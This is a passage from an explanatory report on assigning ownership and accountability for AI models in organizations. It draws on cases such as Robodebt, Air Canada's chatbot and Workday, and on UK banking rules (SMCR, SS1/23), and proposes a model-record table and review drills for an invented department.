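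Human operators were not blamed in the official findings on any of the four cases. The Robodebt Royal Commission's referrals concerned a minister and senior officials, the Dutch committee blamed whole institutions, and the Canadian tribunal blamed the airline. Robodebt had already removed most of its human operators, so there were fewer to blame.

Elish's idea works better as a description of how organizations defend themselves. Air Canada said Moffatt should have clicked on the link. Workday says its customers make the decisions. Veterans Affairs leaders stressed that clinicians were responsible for how they used the chat tools. In the two government cases, the burden fell on parents and benefit recipients, who were outside the organization and had to disprove what the authorities had assumed about them. If nobody had investigated, they would have gone on suffering the consequences of other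 people's mistakes. The operators Elish described were at least employees, who might have had a union or a colleague to defend them.

### Is the problem in how people divide the work?

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, argues instead that looking for the one responsible organization can be a mistake, because several organizations linked by flows of data often produce a system's results together. Each organization also has what the paper calls an "accountability horizon", beyond which it can't see who else is involved or what they are doing.

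Workday's case fits this account closely. The employer sees its own applicants and a score. The supplier builds the tool but says it has no right to demand its customers' data, and it acquired some of the disputed features by buying another company. The rejected applicants see only an email. Lin's ruling that a supplier can be an agent lets them sue a company whose role they could not see, but the dispute over evidence shows that they can still see little of it after suing.

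The account adds less in the Air Canada case. A supplier may have built the chatbot, but Moffatt could get full compensation without knowing who built it. When the loss is small and the error is obvious, it works well to make the organization that deals with the customer pay, and let it recover the money from its suppliers if it can.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers about guidelines for responsible AI. The engineers often thought they lacked the power, ability or responsibility to answer the questions in the guidelines. Software is built in modules so that people can work on one part without understanding the rest, and many of the engineers assumed that ethical problems belonged to whoever worked on the software before or after them. Widder and Nafus suggest instead that people take responsibility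 for what they can see and influence from their own position, including their dealings with the people next to them in the supply chain.

Their interviews come closest to explaining Robodebt, although it involved two departments and no AI engineers. The branch that built the system knew little about benefits law, and the department that knew the law did not follow what the branch built. Withnell's deception was a separate cause that no theory about modules explains, but the division of work made it easier. He had to convince only a couple of officials in another department, who were not going to look at the system themselves. In the Netherlands too, the benefits office could point to the courts, which had approved its strict approach, and the courts could point to the law.

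Divided work therefore explains three of the cases better than the other explanations do, but it doesn't excuse the people involved. Palmen saw the problem from inside one office and wrote it down, roughly as Widder and Nafus ask, and her superiors had the information they needed.

### What liability leaves unrepaired

Courts are good at treating an organization as a single person. Moffatt did not have to find out which team ran the chatbot, and Air Canada could not escape liability by blaming its own chatbot. The same would apply to the invented department if someone got food poisoning at a kitchen that unit D had ranked as safe, provided the law allowed a claim.

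But if a court ruled against the department, the department still would not know who should have noticed the bad ranking. The court could award damages or order the department to stop using the list, but it could not repair D's copy or settle whether B should help. Some courts appoint outside monitors to make sure an organization changes, but a monitor still needs someone inside who knows how the model works.

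The best argument for liability is that it can still push organizations to assign responsibility themselves. Its effect depends on the size of the payment and who pays it. C$812 probably gives an airline little reason to reorganize, and Australian taxpayers, not the officials who designed the scheme, are funding the Robodebt settlements. The Royal Commission's recommendations, which included independent legal advice on budget proposals, were a more useful remedy. By February 2026, the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

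Fear of liability can also weaken internal accountability. Workday kept its bias tests out of court partly by saying that they were done for legal advice and that it did not use them for business. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that other companies put lawyers in charge of such tests for the same reason. Lawyers can still tell engineers to fix whatever the tests reveal, but a company that wants to keep its results out of court has a reason to show them to as few people as possible. That may exclude the engineers and customers who most need to know about a fault.

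## Which ways of assigning ownership work?

Courts can make an organization pay for harm, but it still has to decide who looks after each model. It could give every model to one central office, let each unit own what it uses under central rules, leave responsibility with the supplier, or make a named senior person liable. No study seems to have compared these arrangements directly. The evidence comes from organizations that have tried one of them, usually mixed with another.

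### One central owner

The case for a central owner is strongest when many units depend on the same model. One office could combine their error counts, bargain with the supplier and order all of them to stop using the model. It would also make better use of scarce experts. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials from all five agencies interviewed said that limited access to experts, such as data scientists, was a problem when buying AI.

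Few people want a central office to own everything. The Trump administration comes closest with its policy of moving federal purchasing to the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer. GSA has government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and runs a shared platform called USAi. It also tests the leading models repeatedly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices, and few agencies would do that much testing alone.

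The main objection is that a central office doesn't see how each unit uses a model. GSA can test how well a model summarizes text, but it won't know that a clinic has started to base treatment on the summaries. Buying through a shared contract can also limit what a unit can demand from the vendor. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to get a tool for drafting local disaster plans, because a new contract would have taken too long. It then couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

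A central owner would also be slow. If a team of five spent one person-week on each of the 367 uses of AI at Veterans Affairs, one round of reviews would take about 17 months, and suppliers would have replaced many of the models by then.

Supporters could reply that the central office should own the models and each unit should own its uses of them, since a department has far fewer foundation models than uses. That seems right, but the models and their uses would no longer have a single owner.

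### Local owners under central rules

OMB's rules for civilian agencies and the Pentagon's federated approach both work this way. The manager who runs inspections can recognize a bad ranking and stop using it the same morning. That manager also benefits from the AI, so it is fair that they have to check it.

However, local owners can't see what they have in common. Business units at the IRS, for example, bought similar tools without knowing it. An owner also has little reason to spend time on a fault that mostly hurts another unit.

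Local ownership depends on central teams that organizations seem quite willing to cut. The IRS's AI governance team had lost most of its staff, so defenders of local ownership can fairly blame the center for the failure there, but only if they accept that local units need a working center. At a minimum, the central office needs the right to collect every unit's error counts and the power to stop a shared model. The Pentagon's chief information officer used such a power to remove Claude, but the CDAO has no general power to do so.

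### Making the supplier responsible

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a fault in a foundation model, that is often the developer, which can repair the model once for everybody. Each customer would have to discover the fault separately and couldn't fix it. The EU's AI Act partly follows this logic by giving providers the heavier duties. Judge Lin's rulings that Workday may be liable for its part in its customers' hiring also partly follow it.

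But a supplier can't answer for a use it doesn't know about, such as unit D's list of kitchens. Customers also sign contracts that give them little to enforce. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the new capabilities quickly, and officials told GAO that they then couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. GSA itself acquired a chatbot that a vendor had added to maintenance software, though nobody had written a requirement for one.

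Better contracts would address part of this objection. Maven's officials now set performance requirements before awarding follow-on work, and a contract could also require the supplier to disclose which model a product contains, give notice before changing it and help investigate faults. The Pentagon can probably get such terms, but a small town probably can't.

British bank regulators hold a bank's board and senior managers responsible for the risk of a model even when somebody else supplies it. This seems the better rule. A customer can try to recover its losses from the supplier, but somebody in the customer's organization chose the product and should be able to explain why.

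### Naming a senior person

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote in its 2013 report that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

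Senior managers include the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and the chairs of important board committees. Regulators approve them before they start. Each has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of how those responsibilities fit together. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, and regulators can fine those who don't. The firm itself certifies every year that less senior staff in other risky jobs are fit for their roles.

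The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, connects this regime to models by requiring one or more senior managers to answer for how the whole bank manages its models. The bank must also document an owner, users and developers for each model. SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

- The owner makes sure that somebody monitors the model and that its inventory entry is accurate.
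- The users make sure that they use it for its intended purpose and take its known limits into account.
- The developers make sure that they build and test it to the bank's standards.

As under SR 11-7, the bank needs a firm-wide model inventory, but this one should also help it identify direct and indirect dependencies between models. Each entry compares a model's intended use with its actual use, so an accurate, current entry for B's complaint sorter would reveal its use for D's kitchens. The PRA has since amended the statement, for example to cover stress-testing models, according to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*.

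Under the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), a senior manager can delegate tasks but still answers for the system as a whole, while owners and users answer for individual models. Banks had objected that the senior manager's duties were too prescriptive and overlapped with those of the business lines. The regulator replied that the role was additional.

### Is personal liability fair, and does it help?

A named senior manager might take the blame for something they couldn't control, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones. The case of TSB, a British bank, shows how the regime deals with this risk. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which immediately began to fail. The problems affected all its branches and a large share of its 5.2 million customers, and TSB didn't fully recover until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

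The PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had assured the board that the main supplier was ready without making sure that TSB had enough evidence of this. The PRA punished him for failing to take reasonable steps within his control before he vouched for the supplier, not for every fault in the platform. A manager who vouches for a vendor's AI could be in the same position.

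The supplier belonged to TSB's parent group, and the PRA's outsourcing rules apply to such a supplier just as they do to an outside company. If B and D were separate companies in a banking group, D would have to check B's work as carefully as an outside company's.

O'Connor, a compliance writer, called this fine "relatively rare". The strongest evidence that the regime changes behavior comes from people who work under it. In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94 percent of the senior managers and 96 percent of the firms that responded said it had changed behavior for the better. Some firms mentioned better handovers between senior staff, which are needed when a model loses its owner.

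Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the survey covered less than 10 percent of regulated firms. Even so, about 120 replies are enough to show a majority this large. The bigger problem is that the regulator ran the survey, and few firms want to tell their regulator that its flagship policy has failed. The PRA itself advised caution for this reason.

Its other evidence is mixed.

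| Measure | Result | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank employees who believe their leaders take responsibility | 58% in 2016, 66% in 2019 | The group of banks surveyed changed, and there was no comparison group |
| Supervisors who said the regime helped them hold people to account | About 70% | They work for the regulator |
| Cuts to bonuses after serious failures | Nearly 400 failures led to cuts in 2014–2018 | The data doesn't show that the regime added to them |
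| Reports of disciplinary action against senior managers | 16 in about four and a half years | Firms may not report every case |

Firms reported roughly one disciplinary case a year for every 2,200 of the approximately 7,850 senior roles. The regime probably did more to clarify people's responsibilities than to punish them. Nobody has shown that it made banks' models more reliable, and the evaluation came before SS1/23.

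The government now wants to halve the regime's burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) would keep individual accountability but move much of the detail from law into the regulators' rules. Some respondents warned that cutting too many senior roles could leave risks without an owner.

For a large organization, the best arrangement is probably a mix much like the one in SS1/23. A local owner answers for each use, a central office keeps the full list and can stop a shared model, the supplier has to disclose changes, and a senior person answers for whether the arrangement works. A mix gives people more chances to blame each other, so each party needs a written list of duties.

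### Which tools keep ownership up to date?

The best-known American guide is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary, and NIST is revising it. The framework calls for an inventory of AI systems, clear roles, reviews at a set frequency, and procedures for phasing systems out safely. *Govern*, part of the framework's playbook, suggests making a specific person or team responsible for the inventory and documenting what each system depends on and what depends on it. This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence on whether organizations that follow it catch more faults.

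**Bills of materials.** A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program. An AI bill of materials also lists the models, ideally with their versions and the models they came from. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for these lists, now have fields for this information. Unit C could then learn that its product contains M without asking.

The best argument for such lists comes from ordinary software. In December 2021, engineers around the world had to find every program that contained Log4j, a small free component with a dangerous flaw. A US government review board later reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The Pentagon's contractors had to do a similar search for Claude. Both cases show the work organizations face when they don't know what their systems contain, but they don't show that a list would have been accurate. Vendors often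 have no duty to disclose what is inside a product, as the PRA acknowledged when banks raised the problem.

**Approvals that expire.** Owners could have to renew their acceptance of a model every year, so that someone notices when a model's owner has left. Experience with the yearly certificates for British bank staff is discouraging. Large firms told HM Treasury that they carried out thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. These firms have an interest in ending the certificates because they bear the costs, but the complaint is believable, since a manager who has to renew 300 approvals in January will hardly read them.

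**Changes that force a review.** It may work better to tie a review to an event, such as a new version, a new purpose or the owner's departure. The difficulty is that many small changes can add up. Suppose B must repeat its approval test after any edit that alters more than 5 percent of its urgency ratings. It makes ten edits, each of which alters a random 2 percent. None triggers a review, yet the share of ratings that have changed at least once is

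1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

B should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one the department approved. In SS1/23, the PRA already asks banks to watch for changes that accumulate. In *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), slides for a discussion with banks, the PRA warned that checking every six months may not be often enough for models that adjust themselves.

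**Someone should be able to switch the system off.** Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. The PRA suggests that banks consider kill switches for extreme cases, along with fallback models that they have approved in advance, because a manager without a replacement will hesitate to stop a system. It also helps to let a second person, who has no stake in the system's success, switch it off.

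### A record for the four units

The invented department could combine most of these tools in a short record for each system. In the record, "base model" means the foundation model the system is built on, and "parent model" means the model that a unit copied or trained further. A real record would list people's names as well as their jobs.

| Field | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
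| Base model | M | M | M, according to the contractor | M |
| Version | Whatever the developer now offers | Sorter 1 | Unknown | Sorter 1 |
| Parent model | None | M | None known | B's sorter |
| Purpose | Drafting letters and summarizing documents | Sorting complaints by urgency | Finding errors in license applications | Choosing which premises to inspect first |
| Owner | Office manager | Project lead | Licensing manager | Inspections manager |
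| Deputy | Senior clerk | Analyst | Contract officer | Vacant |
| Review date | June 2027 | March 2027 | March 2027 | January 2027 |
| Power to stop | Owner, or central office | Owner or deputy | Owner, or contract officer | Owner, or head of inspections |

The gaps are useful even before anything goes wrong, because they show that C doesn't know which version it is using and that nobody would take over D's system if its manager fell ill.

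**The department has to withdraw M.** The central technology office searches for M as the base model and finds all four systems, along with whom to call about each one. The old inventory would have shown only two. But the record doesn't show how D will choose kitchens next week, which prompts and documents staff have built around M, or whether a ban on M covers a version that B has trained further. C's entry is accurate only if the contractor's information is.

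**Suppose B's sorter starts to rate complaints from one neighborhood as less urgent.** Once someone notices the fault, which depends on local and pooled monitoring, B's lead searches for systems whose parent is B's sorter, finds D's, and calls the inspections manager, who can stop D's system. D uses the sorter for a different purpose, so it also has to test whether its ranking has the same fault. If B later fixes the fault and calls the result Sorter 2, the version field will show that D still runs Sorter 1.

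**B's lead leaves.** The personnel office tells the central office, the analyst takes over temporarily, and the approval lapses in 30 days unless a new owner accepts it. The parent field is useful again, because D should know that someone it relies on has left. But the record contains none of what the lead knew. If the analyst leaves too, the department could appoint a new owner the same day and still have nobody who can retrain the model.

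The record's main omission is that it shows who can stop each system but not who can repair it. A ninth field naming that person would help. For D, the entry would have to be "B's analyst, who has not agreed to help", which might prompt the two managers to make an agreement before they need one.

The record also has to include D in the first place. The department could keep its fine-tuned models in a store that releases a copy only after the recipient fills in an entry. The analyst in B could still send D the file directly, but the official route would be easy enough that most people would use it.

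### Do agencies keep what they learn from buying AI?

When an owner leaves, the organization loses knowledge about suppliers as well as models. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. OMB had told agencies to use an online collection run by GSA to share what they learned. But as of September 2025, none of the four agencies had a policy requiring officials to collect lessons from AI purchases.

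Veterans Affairs bought a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking. It dropped the tool in January 2023 because the improvement over what it already had didn't justify the cost. Officials documented no lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

FEMA staff noticed that a model for finding storm damage in aerial images had trouble distinguishing different types of dwellings. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They gave the vendor comments on the model's accuracy but did not document those comments. FEMA then kept the vendor for another year, so a colleague in another region could have relied on the model without knowing its weaknesses. FEMA has since retired the tool.

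GAO did not trace any failure to a missing lesson, and 13 purchases are too few to show how often this happens. But officials at every agency it interviewed said they had to work out for themselves how to buy AI. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. The record above could also help if owners had to list known faults in it and keep the entry after the system was retired. Under SS1/23, banks should keep decommissioned models in their inventories.

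### Won't the register just become paperwork?

British banks work under some of the most detailed model rules anywhere, and their model inventories still contain mistakes. Their regulator, the PRA, found cases in which a bank's policy rated all AI models as at least medium complexity while its inventory listed some as low. Model risk managers from ten banks and building societies, brought together by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman (2025), described gaps in inventories, monitoring and validation. The firm sells advice on such problems, but its account fits what the regulator found.

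Longer entries make the problem worse. If people fill in each field correctly 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, an entry with eight fields is entirely right 66 percent of the time. An entry with 32 fields, like those for some high-impact uses in the federal inventory, is entirely right 19 percent of the time. A ninth field on repair is worth adding, but most other fields probably aren't.

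A short record also takes little time to write. At half an hour per entry, recording all 3,611 uses in the 2025 federal inventory would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. Getting answers from vendors and keeping the entries current would take more time, but the total would still be modest beside the 33,000 hours that one department spent on Log4j.

People keep a record accurate when they need it for something else. The department could require the record to have a current owner before it pays for a model or gives staff access to it. If the review date passes, the system should alert first the deputy and then the head of the unit rather than cut off the tool automatically, which could do more harm than a late review.

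The department could also run a drill twice a year. The central office could pick a model, time how long it takes to find every use of it, and call the deputies to ask whether they know how to switch it off. It could then check the record against invoices and network traffic to look for systems like D's that nobody has entered.
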